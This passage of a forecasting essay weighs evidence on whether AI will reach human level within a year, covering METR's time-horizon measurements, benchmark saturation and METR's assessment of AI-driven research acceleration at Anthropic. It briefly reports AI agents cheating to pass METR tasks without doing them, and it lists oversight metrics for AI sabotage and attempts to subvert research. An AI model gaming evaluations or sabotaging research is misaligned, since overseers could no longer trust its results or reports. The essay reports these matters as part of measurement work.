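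This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive, since most of it was on the easy stretch. The growth after o1 was on the steeper part of the scale, so Fithian's correction doesn't account for it. He also found no sign of another easy stretch among the longer tasks. Such a stretch would appear if long projects were no harder than medium ones, which is one way the trend could bend upward.

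### Why the measurement gets worse as models improve

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

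That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at four months per doubling. We can't determine from a measurement this uncertain whether AI will reach a given horizon within a year. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview, so that model's result is better read as a lower bound.

New long tasks are expensive. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. At the same hourly cost, fifty tasks of a working month each would cost more than $5 million. Timing a person on a year-long task takes a year no matter how much is spent, so the results would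 arrive after the deadline for a one-year claim. METR could estimate the times instead, but the argument would then depend heavily on those estimates.

Even the existing human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon could then be 7 hours or 37, which would shift the date when horizons reach a working month by nearly five months, assuming they double every four months. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look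 too short. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't published.

An AI agent may also cheat by finding a way to get a passing score without doing the task, so METR searches the runs for cheating and has several people review the suspicious ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at three different horizons in June 2026, depending on how it scored the cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure may penalise a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out shrinks a sample that already has too few hard tasks.

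### Tasks with no answer key

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measurements are close to worthless because it timed a small, biased sample of people on contrived tasks. A computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. The sample is a good reason to distrust the exact horizons, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that it matters less for the growth rate. Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer, and METR largely accepts it. In METR's own tests, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

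METR also warns that its human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster, so a task that takes that employee eight hours could be well beyond a model with an eight-hour horizon. The gap is wide on companies' own tasks. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours.

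Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These differences matter a great deal for any definition of AGI that covers every occupation. If AI's horizon in one profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that profession is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at the four-month rate.

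On 20 November 2026 METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks requiring judgment.

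In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AGI is not a milestone*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short. The evaluation-design result is directly relevant to the one-year claim because an automated researcher has to decide what is worth measuring. But a score of zero doesn't show how far the models are from succeeding, and scores on other tests have gone from near zero to near perfect in little more than a year.

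METR has also tried to measure what AI research costs. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement, with the AI cheaper below that budget and the person cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. People still used larger budgets better, even though the contest has a clear score and so should suit AI. However, the human cost is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

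### How quickly benchmarks fill up

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best models answered about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts from over 100 fields, up from about 5% at the start of that year. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25%.

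Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier then rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later one came from a corrected set of 43 problems and the earlier one from the original 50. Still, errors in a few problems can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

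A near-perfect score on a benchmark shows that a model can do those problems, but little else. A model that scores 98% could be one year from human level or ten. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

Labs also choose what to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, though it had too little early data to be conclusive. Mathematics tests would therefore saturate quickly whether AI was about to match people at everything or labs had only found a very good way to train models on problems with checkable answers.

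ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be harder to train for. Its interactive puzzles are unfamiliar, and people can solve all of them. When it launched in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that six months later Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it sees and remembers. Astra got the lower score with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It got the higher score with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information it can draw on at any one time.

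The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is also legitimate for judging what AI can do, since a customer would use the best available software too. But the 37-point gap shows how much depended on well-designed memory, which matters even more in a job that lasts for months. Both scores are far above 0.5%. Either should raise the probability of human-level AI more than another mathematics record does, because the puzzles test learning in an unfamiliar setting, though they still have a defined goal and an automatic score.

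### Mathematical proofs

By late 2026, the most striking evidence came from single achievements. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years. In November, Mowshowitz made the much larger claim in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

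Mowshowitz treats the result as established, but his statement isn't independent verification, so the proof should count as a claim until outside mathematicians confirm it. If Lean accepts the proof, they mainly need to check that the statement it proves is the Riemann Hypothesis and that it uses no extra assumptions, without having to read all 76,000 lines.

If the proof holds up, it will be very hard to maintain that AI only recombines what people already know. It would also be stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because no answer existed for the model to see in training. Even so, its likelihood ratio for human-level AI within a year may be moderate. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, since a program like Lean can reject bad attempts with little computation. A single success also doesn't show how much the human mathematician contributed or how many other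 problems the AI failed on, whereas METR's horizon, despite its faults, takes failures into account.

In the same month that Mowshowitz reported the proof, METR's staff rejected every evaluation that public models had designed for its judgment tasks. AI can do well at proofs and badly at judgment tasks, but a definition of AGI that covers nearly all intellectual work requires it to do well at both.

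### What would be surprising enough

An AI system that can do software tasks that take a person a working month would be weak evidence that human-level AI is a year away. At the recent rate of progress, we should expect such a system around the middle of 2027 whether or not human-level AI follows soon after. Convincing evidence would be a result that we would rarely see if human-level AI were still years away.

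One candidate for strong evidence is a model that completes month-long projects in several unrelated professions 80% of the time. The projects might include a company audit, a laboratory study and the preparation of a court case. They would have to be new and unpublished, and experienced professionals would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the work. If, for illustration, such a result would appear in 60% of the years just before human-level AI and in 3% of other years, its likelihood ratio would be 20. That would raise a 5% probability that human-level AI is a year away to 51%, or a 1.4% probability to 22%.

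METR has already built part of a test for the narrower claim about automated AI researchers. Its researchers have so far wanted to use none of the AI-designed evaluations. It would be a large change if they couldn't tell such evaluations from their colleagues' best work and wanted to use them about as often. The result would be even more persuasive if the model had chosen the research question itself.

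Even the test across professions would leave out much ordinary work. Somebody has to define each project before the model starts, whereas employees often have to work out what needs doing while colleagues disagree and the goal changes. The model would also start each project afresh, so the test couldn't show whether an AI would learn about a job's clients, systems and past mistakes as a person does over a year.

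Reliability also matters for long jobs. An AI that succeeds at each step 80% of the time and can't repair its mistakes would finish a ten-step job only 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 90% of the time. METR publishes time horizons only for success rates up to 80%, and measuring much higher rates on month-long projects would take hundreds of such projects.

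## Measurements of research speed inside AI labs

A lab's research speed is more direct evidence that human-level AI is a year away than time horizons or benchmark scores are, because it shows how quickly better models are coming rather than what finished models can do. A lab that is about to have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) should already be using AI to do much of its research. Faster research would also mean that forecasts based on past trends give dates that are too late, because those trends come from years when people did nearly all the work.

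Research speed can mean how fast programmers write code, how fast they do their whole job, or how fast a lab's models improve, and these can differ widely. AI may let a programmer write code ten times as fast, but the whole job will speed up less because it also includes reading, meetings and deciding what to build. Even if everyone at a lab worked twice as fast, its models might not improve twice as fast, since experiments also need computing power. The pace of model improvement matters most for the one-year claim, and outsiders can see only part of it.

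### What a lab could measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking the extent of automation in AI research and its effects. They divide the research into thinking of ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and note that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering. Several of the metrics concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and can control the research.

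| Method | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how AI-only, human-only and mixed teams compare; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; AI's tendency to misbehave; computing power needed for a fixed level of performance |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operating records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
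| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the lab divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

The comparison of teams comes closest to testing for a SAR, because it would show whether AI-only teams beat people working without AI. If AI-only teams also beat mixed teams, people would no longer add anything on those tasks. But the experiment is expensive, because a lab has to recruit skilled researchers, set rules for how people and AI work together, and give every team matching tasks. The result depends on how good the human participants are.

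Compute efficiency is a useful measure because it separates the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. If a lab can reach a fixed score with half the computing power it needed a year earlier, its efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues expect that efficiency would make large and sustained gains if AI were speeding up the discovery of better methods.

Company records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A falling number of researchers suggests automation, but a growing lab could automate heavily and still hire. Computing's share of spending rises when AI replaces staff, but also when a lab buys more chips for larger training runs. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several metrics together. They suggest labs could share the most sensitive ones only with outside auditors or a few government officials, which is close to what Anthropic did with METR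 in 2026.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of research speed at a frontier lab. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

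The main result is METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgment is more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about the index itself.

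The result surprised METR because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a clear acceleration would require a large increase in some other input. Most METR staff on the project came to believe the pace had roughly doubled, but the team still disagreed about parts of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already expected short timelines, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

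METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within twelve months. It saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithmic improvements, data, or computing power for training and experiments. However, METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding removes one objection to a one-year claim, but progress can continue for twelve months without reaching human level.

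### How solid the factor of two is

METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the index in other reasonable ways. A value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in three at its earlier pace.

The biggest doubt is about the baseline, because the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide.

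The history of the industry makes the first explanation plausible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when reasoning models emerged and labs turned to reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely in the industry's faster period. If Anthropic was slower than others to benefit from the new methods, part of its later acceleration was catching up, and that part would end once it had caught up.

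The index also consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, and faster progress on those may not carry over to research judgment, which labs want from their models too. METR's staff rejected every AI-designed evaluation in its later tests of public models, which is a reason to take this concern seriously. But METR saw evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks are also getting saturated, which could hide part of the improvement.

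Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation.

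The unreleased models complicate the comparison because they have no release dates. A fair comparison must date old and new models the same way, for example from the end of training. Suppose an analyst dated older models from their release, but the newest from the end of its training, two months before it would have come out. Twelve months of progress would then seem to have taken ten, and a true ratio of 1.6 would be measured as 1.9. METR also worked mainly from Anthropic's own scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

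A yearly average can also differ from the current rate. Suppose again that the index used to gain ten points a year and gained nineteen in the latest year. It could have risen steadily, or a single new training method could have added eight points in the first three months, followed by eleven in the other nine. In the second case, the current rate is under fifteen points a year, about 1.5 times the old one. The average could instead understate the current rate, since METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

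These doubts suggest that 1.9 is near the top of the plausible range rather than in the middle. A real acceleration of around 1.5 would fit nearly all the evidence, including the all-developer estimate and the confidence interval. It would still be higher than Greenblatt had expected.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Anthropic could have sped up without AI, by hiring more researchers or finding a better training method. METR therefore had to estimate the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the speedup that comes from using AI to do the research. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

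METR is confident in ruling out one alternative explanation for the faster progress, which is that training compute began growing faster. Compute that grows at a steady rate, such as fourfold every year, still adds to progress each year, but it can't explain why progress sped up.

Causes other than AI probably contributed a good deal to the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and AI's share has grown since then. This makes it hard to treat the whole rise since October 2025 as evidence that AI is improving AI, because the measurement starts in the months when AI explained the least.

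The table below shows what 80% would mean for different estimates of the overall pace, assuming the percentage applies to the speed gained over the old rate, which is set at 1.

| Current pace | Pace without the added AI help | Multiplier from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

If METR's central estimates are right, the AI help added since the baseline period multiplied Anthropic's progress by about 1.7. AI's total contribution would be somewhat larger, because researchers were already using some AI during that period.

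Nearly all of this help came from AI assisting human researchers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore didn't have a SAR in October 2026. If people must still do 40% of the work at their old speed, assistance can make research at most 2.5 times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest. Going faster requires AI to take over the remaining work, and METR's evidence about when it might do so is thin.

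### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, and the findings did depend on redacted material. METR could still freely publish its conclusions.

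The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can compare the published index results with other tests, but they have to trust METR on whether progress will run into a bottleneck. They also can't see how much algorithmic efficiency improved, which would be one of the best checks on whether research got faster.

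Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

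This reason is believable, since a list of which methods worked and which bottlenecks never appeared would be useful to any competitor. But a lab could give the same reason for withholding embarrassing evidence, and nobody outside can tell which it is withholding. Showing the full report to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules would reduce the problem without revealing anything to competitors.

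Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Seeing it might not settle the matter in either direction.

METR had limits on both its access and what it could publish. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in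 future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic could gain or lose from reporting rapid acceleration. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence that its models were improving quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and an alarming report would support that call. But such a report could also bring unwelcome regulation.

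The redactions weaken the evidence more if readers have less trust in METR's reading of what it saw. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of final years before human-level AI would show a real doubling of research speed, compared with 15% of other years. A confirmed doubling would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise a 5% probability to 24%. But suppose METR would report a doubling 90% of the time when one had occurred and 10% of the time when none had. Its report would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.7 and raise the 5% probability to 16%. If METR reported a doubling 30% of the time when none had occurred, the ratio would be 2.2 and the probability about 10%.

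### Anthropic's own account of its speed

Before METR's assessment, outsiders depended mostly on the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of its main complaints was that a survey of how staff used the models had a small sample and overly coarse questions, whose framing could affect the answers. METR also knew from its own research that people find this sort of question very hard to answer accurately.

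METR's other main complaint was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported finding roughly that. The May review drew on private material as well as the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic supplied, including an internal review of the report, the survey questions and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration.

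The August report gave a figure for how much AI had sped up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions, which left different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic claimed that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

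The public wording was consistent with a central estimate just below 2, but it would have been equally consistent with 1.3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to how much research speeds up. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A lab that measures its own research speed and must act on the result has a reason to describe a borderline figure as below the threshold. This is true however honest its researchers are, so outside measurement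 is worth having even when heavily redacted.

### Code and automated work

Anthropic has also published figures that are easier to understand than the index but less informative about how quickly its models improve. *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024.

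Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this figure implies AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that new lines of code were as useful as old ones. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

His conclusion depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, researchers could do only twice as much of the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would require coding to have taken at least seven eighths of their time. That seems far too high, so either extra code can partly replace other work or much of the new code is of little use.

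A common assumption in economics allows for partial replacement:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here s is the share of time that researchers originally spent coding. If they keep dividing their time the same way and produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of 8^s. That is 2.8 if coding took half their time, and 2 if it took a third. But if each new line is worth a quarter of an old one, the amount of useful code only doubles, and output rises by a factor of 1.4 if coding took half their time.

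The value of the new code therefore matters a great deal, and there are reasons to doubt that it is as valuable as the old. A reader of Kwa's analysis said that easier coding let their own team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. In that case, code output can grow much faster than useful results. Models may also improve more slowly than researchers' output grows, because a researcher with twice as many experiments ready to run may have to wait for chips.

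In September 2026, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index also depends on how accurate those ratings are.

The share of research that AI does isn't enough to determine how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the overall speed, the remaining 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That is quite possible if AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the index is compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a much smaller one.

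The rapid rise may be more informative than the level. Going from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in six months would be unusual if AI could only assist researchers. But labs would hand over the easiest research tasks first, and choosing what to study is probably among the last. The index would be more persuasive if Anthropic published separate figures for each stage of research and had people outside the company rate a sample.

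### What staff believe about their own speed

The most dramatic figure comes from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

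An earlier claim of a fourfold gain had already met with scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says such a claim should mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought this very unlikely. Another outside assessment, *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

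In 2025, METR showed that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own speed. In a randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

Those developers used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. Newer data from METR (2026) suggest that AI speeds developers up. In its follow-up experiment, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though the true effect could be zero in both groups. Many developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI, so the experiment probably underestimated the benefit. As people rely more on AI, it becomes harder to find anyone willing to work without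 it for comparison.

The trial still gives a measure of how wrong self-reports can be. The developers thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's figure from 12 to 8, which is still far above the doubling that METR estimated. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause. Staff may be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most, or counting work they would not have done without it.

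A survey published by METR (2026) in May supports the second explanation. Participants reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They estimated that this value multiplier was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these numbers are too high. The gap between speed and value suggests that forecasters should never use self-reported speed without adjusting it, even when the respondents are AI experts.

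### Other labs

OpenAI and Google have published figures on AI's role in their work, but these are harder to relate to the pace of progress. OpenAI reports its AI's success rates on research tasks, which don't measure how much faster its models are improving. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. That share is compatible with almost any research speed, since engineers may write the difficult half themselves and spend much of the time they save checking the rest.

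A study of OpenAI or Google with the same access METR had at Anthropic would help resolve the doubt about the baseline. If those labs had also roughly doubled their pace since late 2025 while using AI in similar ways, catching up would be a poor explanation for Anthropic's result. If they used AI just as heavily but their models were improving no faster than before, METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration would be hard to defend.

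## Models that turn faster research into an arrival date

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving now. To turn that estimate into an arrival date, forecasters also need to know how quickly the speed-up will grow and how large it will be once AI can do the research without people. Nobody has measured either, so forecasters can accept all of METR's findings and still disagree by years about when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive.

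### A worked example

The first step is to remove the causes other than AI. METR's index estimate is that the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, a gain of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, its share is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

The next step is to assume how AI's part grows. Forecasters usually extrapolate the excess over 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all:

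speed-up after t months = 1 + 0.7 × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the number of months the excess takes to double. If d is five, the speed-up is 2.4 after five months and 3.8 after ten. If d is ten, the speed-up is 2.0 after five months and 2.4 after ten, and it takes twenty months to reach 3.8. These numbers are illustrative. The five-month figure comes from the August update by Lifland and colleagues, and is Kokotajlo's median estimate of how long the benefit to programmers takes to double. The pace of a whole lab may grow more slowly.

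The last step is to choose the speed-up that counts as full automation, which has no agreed value. If d is five months, a speed-up of 3 is 8 months away, 5 is 13 months away and 10 is 18 months away. If d is ten months, all three waits double.

The starting value is also in dispute. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord reads the index as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. The table applies METR's 80% to each reading and uses a threshold of 5.

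| Total pace | AI's part | Months to 5, excess doubling every 5 months | Months to 5, excess doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR) | 1.7 | 13 | 25 |
| 1.63 (dprkay) | 1.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 1.3 | 19 | 37 |

Replacing METR's reading with Ord's delays the date by six months in the faster column, while changing the doubling time delays it by at least twelve months. The public argument has mostly been about the slope of Anthropic's index, but the date depends more on how fast the speed-up grows, and METR's single reading isn't enough to measure that.

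The same formula gives the total progress in a year. If the speed-up stayed at 1.7, the next twelve months would bring as much progress as 1.7 years at the old pace. The total would be 2.1 years if the speed-up's excess over 1 doubled every ten months, and 2.8 years if it doubled every five. Someone who thought in November 2026 that a SAR was four years away at the old pace should not expect one within a year, even on the fastest of these assumptions.

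### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a lab's researchers must work much more than twice as fast for its models to improve twice as fast. She took no part in METR's investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

She starts from the fact that models improve because labs train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives growth rates for both. Training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms were adding a factor of 3, and improvements after the main training run were adding another factor of 3. In doublings per year, that is 2.2 from computing power and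 3.2 from methods, or about 5.3 in total. To reach 10.7, about double that total, with computing power still supplying 2.2, methods have to supply 8.5, which is 2.7 times their old rate. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour when the computing power for experiments is fixed. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, she assumes methods are improving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and later ones take more work.

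Cotra notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But METR gave those reports little weight, and her figure depends heavily on her assumption about experiments. Improving methods 2.7 times as fast would take 4.4 times as much labour if labour accounted for two thirds of research output, and about 20 times as much if it accounted for one third. Anyone who finds a twentyfold gain implausible has to conclude that experiments matter less than the one-third share implies, or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

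Cotra's square root also lengthens the timeline in the worked example. Suppose the excess in researchers' speed over their old speed doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated for programmers. Because the lab's overall pace rises only with the square root of labour, the excess in that pace would take seven or eight months to double at first and nearly ten later. The lab would take about 20 months instead of 13 to reach five times its old pace, even if ideas don't get harder to find.

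Cotra nevertheless finds that what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She also thinks the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to get a date from METR's figures. They also put AI's part of the speed-up at 1.7 and used several methods to work out when a SAR would follow.

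| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
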